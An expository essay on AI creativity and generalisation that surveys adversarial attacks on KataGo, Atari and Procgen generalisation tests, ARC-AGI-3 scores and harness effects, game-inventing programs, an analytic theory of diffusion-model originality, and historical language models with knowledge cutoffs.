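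KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, 0.08 percent at first and a few tenths of a percent later. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries still beat the retrained networks. One adversary won 91 percent of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 when that network searched 512 positions per move. It won by repeatedly getting the network to give away two stones, an attack that works less well against deeper search. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different kind of network, but newly trained adversaries beat both.

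These results support both sides of the dispute about machine creativity. KataGo failed in positions that ordinary self-play had rarely produced, even though the rules of Go had not changed, so its skill does not cover the whole game. An amateur can see from the board that the ring is in danger. But an existing method found the ring strategy without anyone suggesting it, and the strategy is new, surprising and very effective. The adversary is about as good evidence of narrow creative ability as move 37.

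OpenAI Five had a different limitation, because it played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five players control heroes with different powers. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, and soon afterwards it won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 public games. But players on both sides could choose from only 17 of more than 100 heroes, and OpenAI had excluded items that let one player control several units at once. Human professionals play with the full list and have to adapt whenever the game's publisher changes the rules. The victory is therefore strong evidence of long-term planning and teamwork within that version, but little evidence of how the trained system would have coped with a hero it had never encountered.

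### Small changes to familiar games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, distinguish a general learning method from a trained agent that generalises. AlphaZero's method works for Go, chess and shogi, but a separate agent has to be trained for each game. The team tested trained agents on old Atari video games.

The team altered the running game's memory to produce more than 224 variants of over 33 games. Most of the changes made the games easier or no harder, because an agent that does badly on a harder version might be failing only because of the added difficulty. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, the team stopped all the cars. They removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from *Kangaroo*, and in *Pong* they made the opponent's paddle stand still while the ball travelled toward the agent.

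Agents that were excellent at the original games did much worse on most of these variants. In *Pong*, this happened because the agents had learned to watch the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball and so is a good guide to the ball's height. Standard tools for showing which parts of the screen matter to an agent had also highlighted the ball, so the shortcut went unnoticed until the paddle stopped. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, though its average stayed above the level of expert humans. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped with changes of colour but still failed on most changes to how the game worked.

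Blüml and colleagues conclude that reward alone is not enough, in reply to the hypothesis of Silver, Singh and others that it is. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the hypothesis concerns agents in rich environments. When an agent has only played one unchanging game, nothing in its training favours following the ball over following the paddle, since both earn the same reward. A better conclusion is that an agent trained by reward in a narrow environment learns whatever works in that environment.

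Procgen, a benchmark from OpenAI, offers evidence on whether a more varied world would fix this. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes its 16 simple games, whose levels come from a program, so that no two need look the same. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those and poorly on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, the agents always played the same sequence of levels, much as Atari agents do, and seemed to make good progress. Shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

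Closing the gap took ten thousand levels, for a game that a child picks up in a few minutes, but it needed no new method. Larger networks also did better on unseen levels. This fits Amodei's expectation that a wider range of training tasks will bring wider abilities. The test levels, though, came from the same generator as the training levels and had the same controls and goals, so in Chollet's terms this is only local generalisation. Procgen did not test whether training on thousands of different games would let an agent handle a game with unfamiliar rules.

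### Do people cope any better?

People also play worse when the rules change. Chess players who have spent their lives on principles such as "keep the king safe" find it hard to see good moves that break them. In the study by Schut and colleagues, some of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's move in only 13 of 52 puzzles before they studied its solutions, even though the rules had not changed. A drop in performance therefore does not by itself distinguish machines from people, and a fair test would change the game for both.

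Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 volunteers recruited online, at least eight per game and not chosen for expertise. Each practised one Atari game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variant for 15. Scores were higher on the variant than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, and much higher in 11. They fell slightly on *Bank Heist*, where the variant added police who chase the player constantly, and clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that no longer worked in the new maze. Relying on such a route would be a human shortcut comparable to the agents' watching the paddle. Even there, people lost much less than the agents did.

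The comparison favours people in one respect, since they could learn during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. But the agents had far more practice, having trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed, compared with less than half an hour for the volunteers. The larger difference is that the volunteers already knew that a ball bounces, that cars are dangerous and that a stopped car is not, while the agents began training with no such knowledge.

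*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people who meet an unfamiliar board game run computations like those in AI game systems, only far smaller, looking a short way ahead and judging positions crudely. If so, people need a good general sense of what matters to cope with a new game, not a better search than AlphaGo's. AlphaGo and the Atari agents had no way to acquire that sense from a single game, but a model pretrained on most of what people have written might already have part of it.

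## Unfamiliar games and the invention of games

An AI system could learn what generally matters in games by playing a great many of them, or by pretraining on what people have written. DeepMind first tried having agents play many games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), by its Open-Ended Learning Team, describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates both the landscape and the rules. Goals combine simple relations, such as being near a purple ball. For example, "See your opponent while your opponent cannot see you" amounts to hide and seek. Each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games, and the training software kept picking tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for that agent.

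The agents then earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve, and did well at hide and seek, capture the flag and tag, which the team had kept out of training. So varied training does help with games whose rules are new, a question OpenAI's Procgen experiments had left open. But earning some reward is a weak test, the new games used the same objects and relations as the old ones, and the agents received their goal at the start.

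A 2023 sequel from DeepMind, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, hid some of the rules from its agent. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, which the agent had to find out by experiment. It got several tries at each task and kept its memory between them, but its network's weights did not change. On held-out tasks it adapted about as quickly as people did.

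SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, combines the two routes. It is a Gemini language model trained to play commercial 3D games from the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. TechCrunch reported that the first SIMA completed 31 percent of complex tasks, compared with 71 percent for people, and DeepMind says SIMA 2 doubled its predecessor's performance. It could also follow instructions in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. In a new game it can practise alone, with Gemini proposing tasks and judging the attempts, but most of the time a user tells it what to do. DeepMind says it still struggles with very long tasks and precise control.

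### A game with no instructions

François Chollet's ARC benchmarks test whether a system can learn something new with little practice, which is how he defines intelligence. The first, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), consists of the grid puzzles described earlier and remained largely unsolved for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and remained so for little more than one year, although its puzzles take a person about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the top commercial model scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 percent in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

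In its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the foundation attributes high scores on both tests partly to a shortcut. A developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the reasoning that worked. As evidence that benchmark data leaked into training, the report cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt didn't mention it.

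ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go", so a player can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act on purpose. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

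One game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, is labelled tu93 because a real title might give the idea away. A new player has to find out which coloured shape is the player, where the walls are, what happens on meeting a guard and how the patrols move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how that model tackled the game when it could run code. The model wrote one program to find routes through the maze, another for the combat rules and a third for the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what the game showed.

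The score is based on the number of actions, not thinking time. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI earns (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5. The AI takes as many actions as the person on level 1, twice as many on level 2 and three times as many on level 3, then gets stuck on level 4. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/9) / 15, or about 12 percent. A system that finished every level but took five times as many actions as the person would score 4 percent.

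The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people could solve each game, not that everyone could. The human baseline for a level is the median among the people who completed it, which leaves out those who gave up.

At launch, the best score was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Part of the gap between people and models may have come from the format. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of rule discovery, rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and people no longer had an advantage in number of steps. The comparison is rough because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature. Opus 4.6 also handled one of the original grids well once researchers gave it a strategy, so it could read the pictures.

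### From half a percent to 100

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July 2026. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and said that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the 55 unpublished games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

The scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's post on Astra, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back.

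| Model | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

These are general-purpose language models, and the gap between the columns comes mostly from memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. Clues to a hidden rule are spread over dozens of moves, so a model that loses its reasoning after each one has to keep rebuilding its theory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning turned off scored 96.7 percent in the adapter,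 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two came from different harnesses. OpenAI had already reported 38.3 percent for Sol with the memory features on.

Chollet doesn't think those features are scaffolding for the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This seems right, since the human players also remembered what they had been thinking.

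Scaffolding built for the benchmark gives quite different results. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness for three of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game but left it at 0 on a further one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists purpose-built agents with perfect scores on the public games, but the foundation does not count these scores as evidence of general intelligence, because the builders could study the games. Faisal reports that the best specialised system in the 2026 contest, where entries had to be open source and run offline, scored 72.56 percent on hidden games.

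Preparation through training is harder to detect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, after the benchmark's format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that jump with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says the pattern fits training on the genre, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

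Astra's result is still strong evidence for the breadth claim. One system learned dozens of games it had not seen before, and in the adapter, at maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The Atari agents described in the previous section could not adapt like this; they failed when a paddle stopped moving. However, Astra's run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per attempt.

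The test cannot measure invention. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it measures, but a designer has set the goal of every game, and the player only has to work out what it is. The foundation also says the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

### Ludi and Yavalath

The people who built ARC-AGI-3 found that thinking up new games was often harder than programming them. Almost two decades earlier, Cameron Browne had written a program to invent games as part of his doctoral work at Queensland University of Technology. The program, Ludi, stored board games as trees of rules covering the board, the pieces, the legal moves and the ways a game can end. It made new games by swapping branches between existing ones and making random changes, then discarded any that did not work.

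A general game-playing program then played each surviving game against itself while Ludi took measurements. Some were basic, such as whether games ended in a reasonable time and whether the first player won too often. Others were meant to capture what makes a game exciting. "Drama", for instance, measured how far behind the eventual winner had been during the game. To combine the measures into one score, Browne asked volunteers to compare existing games and gave weight to the measures that predicted the volunteers' preferences.

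Ludi produced 1,389 games, of which 19 were judged viable. That is about one in 73, a much higher rate than the one in 500 that Douglas Lenat reported for his program EURISKO in chip design. The best-known game is Yavalath, in which two players take turns placing a stone on a hexagonal board of 61 cells. A player wins by getting four in a row, but loses by getting three in a row without also making four.

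The two conditions interact in a way that isn't obvious from reading them. Suppose White has two adjacent stones, then a gap, then a third stone in the same line. White doesn't have three in a row, so hasn't lost, and threatens to win by filling the gap. Black must take that cell, but loses if doing so makes three in a row. A good player therefore makes a series of threats that force the opponent into a losing move.

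The Spanish company Nestorgames published Yavalath in 2009, and people who had no stake in the research bought it. Few results in machine creativity have passed such a test. In Boden's terms, though, Yavalath is combinational, because games won by lining up stones are ancient, and so is the idea of making a pattern lose instead of win. Ludi found a combination of the two that works, using a language whose vocabulary Browne had written and a score he had fitted to human taste.

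### Language models as designers

GAVEL (Todd and colleagues, 2024) replaces Ludi's random changes with changes made by a language model. It uses the rule language of Ludii, a later system that grew out of Browne's work and holds more than a thousand traditional and modern games. Todd's team trained a code-writing model to restore missing passages in game descriptions written in this language. To make a new game, GAVEL deletes part of an existing game's description and has the model fill the gap. Because the model has learned what rules look like, its changes make sense far more often than random ones.

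GAVEL sorts games into many types and keeps the best of each, so that one successful formula cannot take over. Game-playing programs rate each candidate on whether the sides are balanced, games reach a result, players have real choices, and stronger players beat weaker ones. GAVEL found well-rated games of types absent from Ludii's collection. This is good evidence of variety, but the raters were mostly programs, and no GAVEL game has a public record like Yavalath's.

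*Mortar* (Nasir and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to video games. A language model writes individual mechanics, a search procedure assembles them into complete games, and a set of players of known strength tries each game. A mechanic scores well if it helps the stronger players do better than the weaker ones. People then judged the games in a user study. The criterion is sensible, because a game in which skill makes no difference isn't worth learning, but it is easy to satisfy. Even noughts and crosses rewards careful play, though most people learn all it has to offer as children.

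DeepMind's *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) took on a smaller task, where quality could be measured more precisely. The researchers, including Tom Zahavy, who argues that language models can't make Einstein's jump, trained models on puzzles from the chess site Lichess. They then used reinforcement learning to reward positions with a single winning move that a deep computer search finds and a shallow one misses, with further rewards to keep the positions varied and realistic. The share of generated puzzles that counted as counter-intuitive rose from 0.22 percent to 2.5 percent, slightly above the 2.1 percent in the human-derived collection.

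Experts rated the generated puzzles as more creative and enjoyable than puzzles from chess books, and close to classic compositions. Three well-known chess authorities praised a selection of them, but people had picked the best from a large output, much as Lenat pruned EURISKO's output every morning. The experiment does show that a reward can serve as a proxy for surprise, which Cropley's argument about probable words gives no reason to expect. However, the experiment used chess, a game that centuries of human play had already made interesting.

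### How close this comes to inventing Go

Yavalath can easily be learned within the five minutes that Hassabis allows in his brief for a new Go. He also wants a game that could occupy a lifetime, and it is doubtful that Yavalath could, since its board has only 61 cells to Go's 361 points. But nobody can tell from the rules alone, and finding out by playing could take generations.

A computer can shorten part of that wait. One way to measure a game's depth is to count the players in the longest possible chain where each beats the next three times out of four. Each step in the chain is about 191 points on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, at 3,144 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, a gap of more than ten steps. Self-play could produce a similar chain for a new game in days.

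DeepMind has done something like this for variants of chess. In 2020, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero through self-play on nine variants, such as chess without castling, and used its games to judge how balanced and decisive each one was. People proposed the rule changes, but a language model could in principle do so instead.

A long ladder would show that a game is hard to master, but not that anyone would want to master it, since plenty of tedious games would have one. Ludi came closest to measuring whether people would want to play a game. It did this by fitting its score to what people already liked, which favours games that resemble older ones. In GAVEL, *Mortar* and the chess work, as in Ludi, the researchers decided in advance what a good result was and the program searched for it. Human designers also rely on playtesters,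 so using other people's judgement does not rule out invention. But a playtest can lead designers to change their minds about what they are trying to make, and none of these systems could do that.

These systems suggest that existing methods can invent games that strangers will pay for, but the "invent Go" standard remains unmet. The ARC Prize Foundation is trying to build a test of that difference. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and that it will target what the foundation calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not only the use of known ones. To score these tasks, the designers will need a way to judge ideas they did not think of themselves.

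## Models whose training data are known

To tell whether a model came up with an idea or recalled it, researchers need to know what was in its training text, but nobody can search a leading language model's training text for every paraphrase of an answer. This leads to recurring disputes about AI-written research ideas, in which one group judges the ideas novel and another finds old ideas in new words. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, expect such disputes to continue for models trained on the whole internet. Researchers can instead train a model on data they chose or generated themselves, then compare its output with everything it was trained on. Such models are small, and their tasks are often artificial.

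### Pictures assembled from patches

Most image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle about this procedure. For a finite set of training pictures, there is an exact formula for the best possible noise remover. Given a noisy picture x, it works out how likely each training picture yᵢ is to be the one under the noise, and moves x toward the likely ones. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on picture i is

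wᵢ = exp(−|x − yᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − yⱼ|² / 2σ²),

where |x − yᵢ|² is the squared difference between the two pictures, summed over all pixels, and σ² is the amount of noise left. Suppose x is at squared distance 10 from one training picture and 12 from another. When σ² is 1, the formula favours the nearer picture by about 2.7 to 1. When σ² has fallen to 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 even if x has not moved, and in fact x has been getting closer all along. The process ends on an exact copy. A perfectly trained diffusion model could therefore produce nothing new, and whatever originality real ones have must come from falling short of their training objective.

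Kamb and Ganguli traced the shortfall to two features of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole picture. Locality means the network adjusts each pixel using only a window around it. Translation symmetry means it treats a patch the same way wherever the patch appears. The best noise remover under these two restrictions uses the same formula, applied to patches. It compares the window around each pixel with every patch of that size from anywhere in the training pictures, and moves the pixel toward the value at the centre of the best match. Distant pixels can match patches from different pictures, so the result is a mosaic whose pieces fit together locally.

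The smallest example has only two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 by 3 pixels. The finished picture can be any black and white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. Vertical stripes qualify if each is at least two pixels wide, because every pixel then matches at least six of the nine in its window. On a grid 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, there are about 4.9 million such striped pictures, not counting other kinds of pattern.

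The theory needs no training run. Its only adjustable quantity is the size of the window, which shrinks as the picture forms. Kamb and Ganguli measured this size in trained networks, then gave the theory's formula and the networks the same starting noise and compared each pair of resulting pictures, on small images of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.9 or higher. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture starts turning into a leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

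This is an unusually complete account of where a machine's originality comes from. In Boden's terms the creativity is combinational, and one can trace each piece to its source. But the mechanism doesn't favour good combinations over bad ones, and trousers with three legs also count as new. The theory also covers only a limited class of models. Many image generators add attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such model the formula's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies training pictures. In many of those cases the network seemed to pick out a coherent object from the mosaic that the formula predicted, and no one yet has an equally exact theory of that step. Language models rely heavily on attention, so the result doesn't transfer to them directly.

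Training on a finite sample complicates the argument that better prediction must bring creativity. The argument concerns how closely a model matches the process that produced the data, but a model can score perfectly on the sample only by copying it.

### Plans that come before the first word

Nagarajan and colleagues studied text-generating models on artificial tasks in which they could count creative answers. They scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. For example, a model that produces 100 strings scores 0.30 if 40 are copies of training examples, 10 break the rules, and the other 50 are new and valid but include 20 repeats.

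Two of the tasks are loose models of combinational creativity. One was inspired by the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline connects two unrelated words, so the writer needs to have it in mind before writing the question. In the artificial version, called sibling discovery, an invented family tree links each parent to many children, and the model must write two children followed by their shared parent. In a harder task, the model must write three points that all connect to one another in an invented network. In both tasks, the model never gets a list of the connections and has to learn them from examples.

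The other two tasks imitate exploratory creativity. The model writes a scrambled list of links that must join into a single circle or a single line. For example, A–C, B–D, C–B, D–A makes a circle, because the links lead from A to C to B to D and back to A. If the last link were D–C, the path would never return to A. Renaming the points doesn't count as a new answer, just as changing only the characters' names doesn't make a new detective story.

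In the sibling discovery task, a model outputs two children and then their parent. Standard next-token training makes the parent too easy to predict, because the model has already seen both children and only has to find the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Once the model has learned the cheat, nothing pushes it to choose a parent first and then pick two of that parent's children. Instead, it has to learn which child tends to follow which.

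With m parents who have n children each, a model that plans the parent first needs on the order of m × n training examples, one for each parent–child link, while a model that learns pairs of siblings needs on the order of m × n². For 10 parents with 100 children each, that is roughly 1,000 examples against 100,000.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared standard training with methods that make a model predict many tokens at once, so that it can't cheat by relying on the earlier part of the answer. One method hides that part during training. Another uses a text diffusion model, which starts from a fully hidden sequence and fills it in over several rounds. On Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, predicting many tokens at once raised the score nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. The standard models failed mainly by copying from the training data.

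Software normally adds randomness as it draws each token. In a separate experiment, researchers instead put a meaningless random string in front of every training example, and gave the model a new random string whenever they wanted a new answer. This worked about as well as the usual method and sometimes better, even when the software always took the most probable next token. The researchers don't fully understand why. One conjecture is that the random string determines a single idea at the start, which the model then writes out, so it doesn't have to keep many possible ideas open at every word. If that is right, it is relevant to Cropley's argument that choosing probable words limits creativity, since the variety here comes from the random string even when every word is the most probable one.

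These results show a handicap in next-token training, but its size in large models is uncertain. The researchers found that next-token training needs more data, not that it fails altogether, and they expect the gap to narrow as the data grow. They did not test models that reason before answering. Such a model could write the parent in its notes first, which would make sibling discovery easy. Notes would help less with the triangles, circles and lines, where no token is a natural starting point. Nagarajan and colleagues also doubt that spelling out candidates one by one is an efficient way to search a very large space. They acknowledge that all the new answers follow the same pattern as the training examples, and that on some tasks every method was far from producing the full variety.

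Aditi Raghunathan, one of the researchers, has since proposed extending the approach to pictures and video. In *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), Raghunathan suggests using a random input to set the layout or mechanism of a scene before the model generates the details. A test should then count two outputs as different only if they differ in structure, not just in colour, texture or viewpoint.

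### Mathematics at a distance from the training problems

OMEGA, a benchmark that Yiyou Sun, Nouha Dziri, Dawn Song and colleagues published in 2025, applies Boden's three kinds of creativity to math problems closer to ordinary schoolwork. Programs generate the training and test problems, so the researchers control how the two sets differ.

- Exploratory: the model trains on counting the rectangles whose corners are corners of a regular octagon (there are 6), and the test uses a twelve-sided figure (15). The method is the same and the case is bigger.
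- Compositional: it learns to find the common factor of two polynomials and, separately, to count the solutions of an equation. The test problem needs both.
- Transformative: it learns to add up short sums such as 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4). The test has a million terms, so the solver has to notice that each term is a difference, 1/n − 1/(n+1), and that almost everything cancels.

The leading models of the time did much worse as the problems became more complex. Training smaller Qwen models on the generated problems improved exploratory generalisation notably, compositional generalisation only a little, and transformative generalisation hardly at all.

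That ordering fits the claim that current training extends known methods better than it changes them. But the models were small and received only a modest amount of extra training. OMEGA's "transformative" problems also rely on tricks its designers already knew, and the cancelling sum is in many textbooks. A large model may solve that problem from memory, so a correct answer isn't clear evidence of invention. OMEGA's training runs are therefore more informative about invention than its scores for large models, whose earlier training the experiment did not control.

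### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at Harvard and MIT asked in 2025 whether a model that predicts well has found the law behind its data. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obey Newton's laws exactly, and it learned to predict the planets' paths. They then examined the force between sun and planet that the model implied. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*, the model produced different laws of gravity for different planetary systems, all of them wrong.

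MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares Kepler with Newton. Kepler's rules and Newton's law give much the same predictions for planets, but Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. For circular orbits, anyone who knows Kepler's third law and thinks of asking about acceleration can derive the inverse-square law in one line. A planet at distance D with period P accelerates toward the sun at 4π²D/P². By Kepler's third law, D³/P² is 1 for every planet, with D in Earth distances and P in years. So 1/P² is 1/D³, and the acceleration is 4π²/D², which falls with the square of the distance. Training a model only to predict the next position doesn't encourage it to consider acceleration.

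Like the Atari agents that tracked the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, the orbit model learned a shortcut that worked on its training task, and in both cases researchers discovered the shortcut only by testing on a different task. The orbit model is also a fair test of the hope that models will discover laws by compressing data. Newton's formula is a far shorter description of the data than any collection of special rules, but the model didn't learn it even from clean data.

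*AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that Newton's law, though only approximate, holds for everything that moves slowly compared with light, whereas the model's laws did not even hold from one planetary system to the next. The study leaves open how far this finding extends beyond one specialised network. A model that had also trained on falling bodies, tides and pendulums would gain more from a single law. Mullainathan told MIT that researchers know how to check a model's predictions but still need "a way to test for whether it has understood well".

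### Models that stop before Einstein

An attempt at the Einstein test needs a historical language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't work reliably, because its later knowledge still shapes its answers.

Early versions were hobby projects. Hayk Grigorian, a student in Pennsylvania, trained TimeCapsuleLLM on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes the model's writing as not consistently coherent. The same article quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni's prediction that a super-smart AI trained on everything the ancient Greeks knew, if asked how to land on the moon, would reply that the moon is a god.

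In April 2026 the independent researcher Michael Hla released GPT-1900, part of a project called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla described observations that physicists of the period could have made and asked the model to explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that the wave theory cannot explain. Another was Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. A modern language model graded the answers.

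Most of the model's answers failed, but a few came close. For the photoelectric effect, 张 reports that the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles the idea of light quanta. It also sometimes came near the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla cautiously concluded that these answers were glimpses, not reasoning that led to a theory. According to 张, the model more often imitated the wording of old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

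Even the model's near-hits are hard to credit as original. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed the theory at length. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and the model's phrase may be an echo of his. Someone could check by searching a corpus of known texts for the phrase, which is impossible for a web-scale model.

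The prompts also contained substantial hints. The photoelectric effect was one of many oddities in the physics of 1900, and nobody then knew that it was among the few that would overturn the theory of light. Including it in a short list directs the model to it. The lift thought experiment is a much bigger hint, because it already contains the step that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make. A judge familiar with modern physics will also tend to recognise the right theory in a vague sentence.

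Hla has also built a version with a later cutoff. Hla's description of the model, *GPT-1905*, reports 3.29 billion parameters and about 40 billion tokens of training text from before 1905. The text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon, because it ends just before Einstein's 1905 papers on them.

### Talkie and the problem of leakage

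Talkie, a language model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. In September 2026 Yakura and colleagues still described it as one of the largest historical models. Its cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, since physicists had relativity and quantum mechanics by 1930, but its builders hope to see whether it can anticipate later discoveries.

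Talkie's forecasts are closer to Mastroianni's prediction than to Einstein's ideas. When asked about 2026, it described steamships that take ten days from London to New York. When asked about a second world war, it answered that none was likely because the nations had had enough, though it named friction between China and Japan as a possible cause. A 1920s newspaper could sensibly have printed either reply. A model trained to continue a period's text will, by default, give that period's opinions, whereas the Einstein test requires an idea that contradicts them.

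Despite a filter, Talkie's training data also included facts from after its cutoff, about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie correctly named the US president in 1936, and 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later text can get in when a 1960 reprint of a 1925 book has a new preface, or when a library catalogue gives the wrong year. TimeCapsuleLLM still writes "Digitized by Google". Modern software for reading scanned pages can insert facts that aren't on the page, so Talkie's builders used older text recognition, which makes more mistakes. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised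 that to 70 percent.

Luo and colleagues tried to close these routes in TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, leaving a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Developers normally teach a raw model to answer questions by training it on answers written or graded by modern people or models, which can leak modern knowledge into it. Earlier projects had mostly not addressed this, and Talkie's builders used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from words in a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Modern models still wrote many of the first thousand questions and ranked the answers, so the separation isn't complete.

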